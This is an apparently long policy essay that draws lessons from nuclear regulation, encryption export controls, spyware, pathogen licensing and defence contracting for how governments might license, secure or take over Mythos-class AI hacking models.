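Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. The American monopoly had lasted four years, even though the government owned the programme, armed guards protected it and plutonium is very hard to make.

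### How the state owns a laboratory without running it

At Los Alamos the government owned the site, and the University of California employed the staff. The 1946 Act let the AEC keep using contractors in its production plants. The contractors had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow the AEC's security rules and get permission before subcontracting.

Contractors still run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The department owns the buildings and equipment, sets the main tasks and the budget, and judges the results, while the contractor hires the scientists and manages the daily work. If the department loses confidence in a contractor, it can replace the managers and keep the laboratory. After security and financial scandals at Los Alamos, the department opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 a consortium that included the University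 of California and the engineering company Bechtel took over. The laboratories also survived two changes of parent agency in the 1970s, and the Department of Energy (2025) describes their work as central to the first agency change.

Contractors' staff can sometimes challenge the agency that funds their work. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, warned that the radiation dose the AEC permitted would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, but in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted releases from power plants about a hundredfold. But Gofman and Tamplin were arguing about public health, and contractors' staff who work on classified hacking research would be no freer to speak than intelligence officers.

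At a contractor-run AI laboratory, the contractor would guard the weights day to day, while the state would decide on the model's release, who could use it and its use in attacks. Outsiders would have no more protection from a government that wanted to misuse the model than if civil servants ran the laboratory.

Custody of nuclear weapons has also been separate from the authority to use them. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the military held nearly all the weapons but could use them only if the president had authorised it, directly or in advance. The 1946 Act had no rules on use. Congress could repeat that omission with an AI law that gives the state a model's weights but does not specify who may order an attack.

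### Private reactors and a regulator that wanted them built

The Cold War had led Congress to create a government monopoly on nuclear technology, and in 1954 it led Congress to loosen that monopoly. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian nuclear power. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission spoke of a "nuclear power race". A new Atomic Energy Act let companies own reactors under licence and see technical data that had been secret. The government kept ownership of the fuel and lent it to them. Competition with a rival power therefore does not always push a government towards ownership.

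The AEC now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. These duties soon conflicted. In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it would be safe there. While the agency was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, and in August it approved construction by three votes to one. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

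The companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and General Electric told Congress that without government insurance it would stop work on a plant it was building. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily because he did not want to write the industry a "blank check".

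The cap encouraged companies to build reactors, but it left open who would pay for damage above it. In return, Anderson's bill required the AEC to publish its experts' safety reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. If AI companies ask for a similar cap, Congress could demand published test results in exchange. It would have to choose the figure carefully, since the 1957 cap of $560 million, a little over $6 billion today, would not have covered the estimated damage from NotPetya.

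### Why Congress split the commission

In 1956 Anderson's staff considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available. By the early 1970s the AEC's promotional role had damaged trust in its safety decisions. When tests raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting, the AEC rushed out temporary rules, partly to avoid licensing delays. Scientists in its own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. A federal court also ruled that the AEC was making "a mockery" of a new environmental law. The AEC announced plans to bury nuclear waste in an old Kansas salt mine before studying the site properly, and had to back down.

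Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The industry also had complaints, and after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 President Nixon wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Congress therefore split the AEC to make regulation both more trustworthy and quicker, two aims that did not fit together well. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. Research and development went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

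The independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half of a reactor's core to melt. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC then set up an office to study such reports and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. These inspectors work for the state, like bank supervisors and unlike the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

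### The Baruch Plan and the inspectors

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

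The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it objected to losing the veto and to intrusive inspections. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement. The Soviets would have had to let foreigners control their nuclear industry while the Americans still had the only bombs. The Cairo Review describes a similar danger in AI. If Washington treats its lead only as something to keep from China, Beijing will see every American safety standard as a possible way to shut China out.

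The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had a more modest task. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons, but it does not own nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for losses as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb.

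Nuclear inspections can miss secret weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run one, partly at sites they had been visiting. Many countries then agreed to give inspectors wider access. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Inspections probably deserve some of the credit, along with American promises to defend allies.

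The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and does not require them to open their military programmes to inspectors. A similar treaty on AI would not require the NSA to let inspectors examine its use of Mythos.

### Comparing a bomb with a model

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Mythos-class models |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | University research, then a state project | Private companies |
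| What a thief needs | The design, plus kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | The weights and enough computers to run them |
| Uses | Destruction and the threat of it | Attack, repair and ordinary work |
| Visibility of production | Large, specialised plants | Large data centres for training, but few machines for running a copy |
| Defensive value | Deterrence | Finding flaws so that people can fix them |
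| Holders | Nine states | At least two companies, with others months behind |
| Damage from one use | Roughly 70,000 to 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima by the end of 1945 | No known deaths on that scale |

The difference in origin weakens the case for treating 1946 as a precedent for nationalisation. Congress mostly moved government property from one department to another. Anthropic is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and belongs to its shareholders, and its staff are not government employees. The 1946 Act is a precedent for keeping a technology the government already has, which is much easier than taking one over.

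The biggest practical difference between AI and the bomb is that AI is easier to copy. Klaus Fuchs's spying saved the Soviets a great deal of research, but they still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos would have the finished product. State ownership of one laboratory is therefore less useful for AI than it was for the bomb, and good security is more important.

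Governments can also draw a useful line between civilian and military uses of uranium, because inspectors can measure how enriched it is. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, whereas a bomb normally needs about 90 percent. No comparable line separates an AI model that repairs software from one that attacks it.

The comparison is weakest on the damage from a single use, which affects how much freedom a government should trade for safety. A hospital can usually restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can undo the destruction of a city. However, criminals and spies hack every day, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A government cannot rely on deterrence to keep people from using hacking models, so it may need tight rules for them even though a single attack does far less harm.

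### Two views of the comparison

Naveen Krishnan, a US Navy Reserve intelligence officer who studies AI-assisted hacking, defends the nuclear comparison in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026), although he accepts that no zero-day has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. He focuses on coercion. Nuclear weapons let a state threaten an enemy it could not defeat in battle, and he argues that Mythos could give almost anyone a power to threaten others that only the strongest governments had before. American strategy has assumed that rival states hold each other in check by hacking each other's networks. A criminal gang has less to fear from retaliation because it has few networks worth hacking.

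The argument about gangs is convincing, but the one about coercion needs qualifying. A bomb remains a threat after the enemy learns about it, whereas a hacker who proves he can get into a power grid gives its owner a chance to find and fix the flaw. Ransomware gangs do coerce their victims, but usually by locking their computers before demanding money.

Krishnan wants one senior official with authority over several departments, and compulsory sharing of information about flaws, beginning with a pilot in the most important industries. He does not ask for nationalisation. His examples are the NRC's cybersecurity rules for nuclear plants and the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground aircraft at once. However, an agency with such a power may not use it promptly. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people and many other countries had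 already acted.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. He was responding to Dario Amodei, who had likened chips for China to nuclear weapons for North Korea. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, Huang told Stanford students that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics chips, and that he recommends the chips to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

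His point is an argument against a ban on all such chips, but not against controls on large quantities. The U.S. Congress dealt with the same problem in 1946 by telling the AEC to supply researchers with fissionable material in amounts too small for a bomb. A government can likewise leave a single gaming computer unregulated and still control the sale of 50,000 chips for a data centre.

Huang made a stronger argument in April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium. Huang called the analogy "lousy" and said that China can make its own chips. Those chips are less advanced, but China has plenty of electricity and can link more of them together. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, which China already has. He warned that export bans would help Chinese chipmakers build a rival industry, and said that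 American and Chinese researchers should talk about which uses of AI to rule out.

Patel replied that, by some estimates, China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Even if Chinese labs could train such a model, he argued, more chips would let them run a million copies rather than a thousand, and a delay of a few months would give American companies time to repair their software. Huang, whose company makes money from every chip it sells, accepted that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better. He also claims that China has all the computing power it needs, and both statements can be true only if the better chips are a convenience and not a real advantage.

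The US government has not treated AI chips like uranium either. It approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*.

### Controlling chips without owning companies

Huang and Patel were arguing about who should get a scarce input, not who should own the companies that use it. US nuclear law treated the two questions separately. From 1954 to 1964 private utilities could own reactors, but the government owned the fuel inside them. After Congress allowed private ownership of fuel in 1964, companies still needed a licence to hold it.

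Advanced chips are easier to control than nuclear material in one respect. Belfield points out that each item on the main international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by far fewer companies. A government that licenses large chip sales affects every developer that needs the chips, including foreign ones.

Buying Anthropic would not give the state control over who gets chips. Anthropic is a customer for chips, so the state would still need another way to stop Z.ai or Moonshot from getting them. The success of nuclear material controls therefore supports export licences and a register of large chip purchases, but has little bearing on nationalisation.

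Chip controls will probably become less effective over time, though, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb but no comparable minimum number of chips for a developer to reach a given level of ability.

### What still applies to AI

The AEC was split because its duties conflicted, and that reason applies to AI despite these differences. The US Commerce Department now has a similar conflict. It promotes American exports and also houses CAISI, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would give it the leading role in stopping dangerous models. A state that owned an AI laboratory outright would be even closer to the AEC's position.

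Congress could give CAISI's work to an independent agency from the start. The objection Anderson's staff raised in 1956 would come up again, because few people can test these models and the companies pay them well. But waiting has risks too. Congress took another 18 years to create a separate nuclear regulator, and by then the public had stopped trusting the old one.

The procedure for licensing reactors is also worth copying. *Public Law 703* (U.S. Congress, 1954), the act that opened nuclear power to private companies, has sections on revoking licences, hearings and court review. A utility that lost its licence could make the Atomic Energy Commission defend the decision before a judge. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026.

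## Encryption, spyware, pathogens and defence contracting

When dangerous technologies were easier to copy than plutonium, or when private companies and universities held them, governments mostly licensed or hired the holders and seldom took them over. This worked fairly well for laboratory pathogens and for weapons with only one buyer, but it did not stop the spread of encryption and did little to protect people whose own governments had bought spyware.

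### Encryption: a munition that fitted on four pages

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Almost no one outside government had the best methods until 1976, when two American researchers published a way for strangers to communicate securely. Companies later wanted to build encryption into ordinary software, but US law treated it as a munition, so they needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s, officials normally refused licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits.

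A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. In January 1997 a Berkeley student using about 250 machines found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Companies made a weak "export-grade" version of their products for foreign customers, and those that could not afford to make two versions sold the weak one at home too.

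*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how odd the US export rules on encryption became. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. The Justice Department investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because foreigners had obtained PGP, his free email encryption program, although it had been posted only on American sites.

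In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption but let the police listen in when the law allowed it.

1. Each chip had its own key. One half went to an agency of the Commerce Department and the other to the Treasury.
2. During a call, the chip sent an extra piece of data that identified the chip and contained the key to that call in locked form.
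3. Police with legal authority collected both halves of the chip's key.
4. They used the halves to unlock the key to the call.

Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, but the US government planned to buy enough of them to make it the standard. Officials asked for public comments and received 320, two of them favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the scheme. The receiving chip accepted the data meant to give the government access if a 16-bit checksum was correct, so about one random fake in 65,536 would pass. A caller who found such a fake could use the chip's strong encryption without the government being able to unlock it.

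After the chip failed, officials spent several years urging companies to deposit their customers' encryption keys with approved third parties. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that this policy ended mainly because the industry said it would slow American technology companies' growth abroad. That is plausible, since a foreign bank had little reason to buy a product that American agencies could unlock.

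Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as economists use graphs, so requiring a licence restrained speech in advance. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no deadline once they had referred a request to the president, and no court could review a final refusal. The third judge thought that code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine.

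This ruling would not protect an AI company much. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* notes that the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999, and the government changed the rules before a larger panel could decide the case. The majority also expressed no view on object code, the form of a program that computers run. Model weights are closer to object code, because people cannot read them to learn an idea. A researcher who published a paper on training a hacking model would have a better free-speech claim than a company that published the weights. But the judges' complaints about procedure also apply to the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter, which Anthropic would have found hard to challenge in court.

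The government relaxed the rules in stages. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries making or distributing encryption products. In January 2000 the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private users. Sales to countries on the State Department's terrorism list, such as Iran and North Korea, remained illegal. According to USIA (2000), foreign employees of US computer companies also no longer needed a licence to work on encryption. The June 2026 letter brought back a similar nationality rule for Anthropic's models.

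Kehl and colleagues, who worked for a group that favours strong encryption, treat this as a clear defeat for export controls. The controls gave the government some time, because most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, and for years that was often the weak version. But anyone with a strong reason to hide could download PGP, so the controls slowed ordinary users more than determined ones, who include most hackers. The controls also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on export-grade keys, which computers could by then crack within hours.

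The encryption case supports leaving code in private hands once it is public, because requiring a licence for the American copy of something foreigners already have mainly hurts Americans. The case is less useful as a guide to unpublished weights, because a reader could retype Snuffle in an afternoon but nobody can rebuild Mythos from Anthropic's description of it.

### Spyware: companies that sell break-ins to governments

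Private firms were already selling states the means to hack well-defended devices years before Mythos. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that can break into a phone without the owner touching anything, read its messages and switch on the microphone. The company says it sells only to governments. WhatsApp said in court that a customer only had to supply a phone number and NSO's system handled the rest of the hack.

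Each foreign sale of the Pegasus spyware needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry. This lets the ministry choose the buyers, but gives it much less control over whose phones they break into. Press reports say that Israel also used the licences to win diplomatic support, which gave it a reason to approve questionable customers. In 2021 an English court found that people acting for Dubai's ruler or his government had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife and her lawyers during a case about the couple's children. Pegasus has also been used against journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation.

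In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its export blacklist. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that officials would now refuse licences to supply the two companies by default. This made American technology harder for NSO to get, but other governments could still buy Pegasus.

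Such penalties last only as long as an administration wants them to. In 2024 the Biden administration sanctioned people linked to Intellexa, the group behind a similar product called Predator, alleging that Predator's users had spied on American officials and journalists. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three of them on 30 December 2025 without publishing an explanation. MS NOW's *Trump administration lifts sanctions on execs tied to spyware company* (2025) reports that the Treasury told Reuters the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa.

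A private lawsuit achieved more, at least for a while. Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. NSO claimed a form of immunity because its customers are states, but the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in 2023 (Clubic, *Spyware Pegasus*, 2026). A judge found NSO liable in late 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages.

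In October 2025 the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, cut the punitive damages to $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. She reduced the damages because courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", CyberScoop reported. NSO had warned that the ban could put it out of business. American investors were taking over the company at about the same time, according to CTech's *Endgame for Pegasus*.

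The ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) accused NSO of creating test accounts on WhatsApp and trying to trick users into opening malicious links. WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, and on 16 October she refused. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the activity, for fear of helping spyware makers, and so had not proved its case. *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) adds that the order stopped NSO from making new accounts but did not clearly ban it from using old ones. NSO has also appealed against the main judgment.

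Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing its defences. Companies that sue over an attack carried out with an AI model may face the same choice between proving their case and keeping their methods secret. People whose phones were infected with NSO's Pegasus spyware have done worse in court than WhatsApp. The Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* reports that a Californian court threw out the El Faro journalists' suit on 30 September 2026, though they plan to appeal.

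Governments have also tried to agree on common rules. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice on how states should control exports of commercial hacking tools and oversee their own use of them. More than 20 states backed the code, but it is voluntary, and Israel was not among the first to sign.

NSO's government customers chose whom to spy on, so nationalising the company would have done little for the victims. The spyware case supports regulation that covers how customers use the tool as well as who may buy it. For a model like Mythos, the law could require the seller to log any offensive use and let a judge examine the logs in private, which would also ease the kind of evidence problem WhatsApp had. The law would need to cover American agencies too, since they are the most likely customers.

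### Pathogens: a licence for the germ, the person and the room

In 1995 a man in Ohio with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post. Congress responded with rules for transferring dangerous germs between laboratories. After someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress extended the rules to cover keeping and using such germs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, and the Department of Agriculture enforce the rules through the Select Agent Program. A "select agent" is a germ or toxin on the official list, which includes anthrax, Ebola and plague.

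About 230 laboratories have registered, including private and university ones. Each must name the agents it holds, the rooms where it keeps them and the people with access to them, all of whom the FBI vets. Inspectors visit at least every three years, sometimes without warning, and check locks, stock records, training and safety equipment. A laboratory needs approval before it sends an agent to another one, and must report a theft, loss or leak immediately. The two agencies can suspend a laboratory's registration, and it may have to pay fines.

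The inspections have missed serious problems. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent, and the university did not report it. A campaign group found out the next year through a public records request. The CDC then suspended the university's select-agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

A bigger failure came to light in 2015, when a private company found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. Dugway, an Army laboratory in Utah, had mistakenly sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories over about ten years. The rules did not cover dead samples, so the anthrax got out in a form that everyone considered safe. The public version of a hacking model carries a similar risk. If a law exempts Fable 5 because of its filters, the law would need a way to keep checking that the filters work.

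Another weakness, which Congress's audit office pointed out in 2017, is that the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run their own select-agent laboratories and so oversee themselves, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Still, a civilian regulator can stop a military laboratory's work if the law gives it the power. In 2019 the CDC made the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick, stop its work on select agents after finding faults in how it treated contaminated waste.

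Licensing also covers only those who apply. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The building contained an unregistered laboratory with thousands of samples, some labelled as dangerous pathogens.

The Select Agent Program supports the case for regulating private holders, and its method would work well for securing model weights. A law could require registration of each model above a certain level of hacking ability, each data centre that stores its weights and each employee who can copy them. The method would work less well for the model's users, because background checks on everyone who asks Mythos to look for a flaw would be slow and expensive if hundreds of thousands of defenders eventually need the model.

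### Defence contracting: one buyer and one use

The US government holds every right over the F-22 fighter that matters for security, although shareholders own its maker, Lockheed Martin. The US Air Force paid for the aircraft's development and decided what it should do, and officials inspect the factories for security. Lockheed cannot choose a target or sell the aircraft to whomever it likes. Japan wanted the F-22, but Lockheed could not sell it because Congress had banned its export in 1997.

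Defence contracting works for a fighter like the F-22 because the aircraft has no civilian use, so the government loses no civilian benefits by keeping it to itself. As the only domestic customer, the government can also dictate the terms. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse the Pentagon's terms because most of its customers are businesses.

If the government treated Mythos like the F-22, a company would need permission even to use it for writing payroll software. Boeing makes both airliners and warplanes, but these are separate machines, so the government can control the warplanes and still let anyone buy the airliners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

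Defence contracting would suit a copy of the model that a military agency runs on its own computers and uses for attacks. The agency could pay for extra training, and the contract could specify who chooses the targets and what the supplier may refuse to do. This arrangement would be soft nationalisation of one copy and one use, and the company would keep its commercial business.

### Copying and civilian use

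Controls on a technology are less likely to last if people can copy it easily, and they burden more people if civilians use it widely. A Mythos-class model appears twice in the table because it becomes easier to copy once someone publishes or steals the weights.

| Technology | How easily people can copy it | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | Very hard, even with stolen plans | None |
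| Dangerous pathogens | Fairly easy for a trained biologist with a sample | Narrow: vaccines and other research |
| Spyware | Easy with the code, but patches make its exploits useless | Almost none |
| Encryption | Almost free | Nearly everyone |
| Mythos-class model on its developer's servers | Hard: a rival has to train its own | Very wide |
| Mythos-class model with public or stolen weights | Easy for anyone with enough computers | Very wide |

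A state can keep fighter jets to itself without much loss to civilians, and the same is mostly true of weapons-grade plutonium. Controls on encryption did not last and cost businesses a great deal. Pathogens fall between these cases and may be getting harder to control. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post for about $100,000.

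A Mythos-class model is unusual in being both useful to almost everyone and, while its weights stay on guarded servers, hard to copy. At that stage, rules for the few companies that hold the weights can work without getting in the way of ordinary customers. Once the weights are public, the model is about as hard to control as encryption was in 1999. It is also more dangerous, because encryption mostly protects its users, while a hacking model also helps people attack others.

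This could happen without theft, because open-weight developers have been only months behind on some tests. A law that licenses Mythos-class models should therefore specify what happens once anyone can download an equally capable one. From then on, limits on who may use the American models would mainly hold back law-abiding defenders, as the 40-bit limit did.
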